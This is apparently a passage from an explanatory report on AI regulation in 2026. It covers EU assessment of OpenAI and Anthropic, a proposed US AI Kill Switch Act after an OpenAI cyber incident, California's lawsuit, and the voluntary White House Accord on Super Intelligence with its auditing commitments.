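Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the power to take a model off the market is difficult to use in practice because a company can reply that it has already switched to another one. He would rather regulators specified precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal cases could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

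### From the break-in to the White House Accord

Within days, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model (OECD, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, 2026). By early August there was a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

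The administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's admission. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

The break-in was one of several pressures behind the signing. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. Google's admission about Gemini came eleven days before the signing.

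Like the promises that Biden obtained in July 2023, the accord is not enforced by law, but it goes further in one respect by involving people from outside the companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor normally reports to the company that hired it, so how much officials learn will depend on whether the companies have to pass the findings on.
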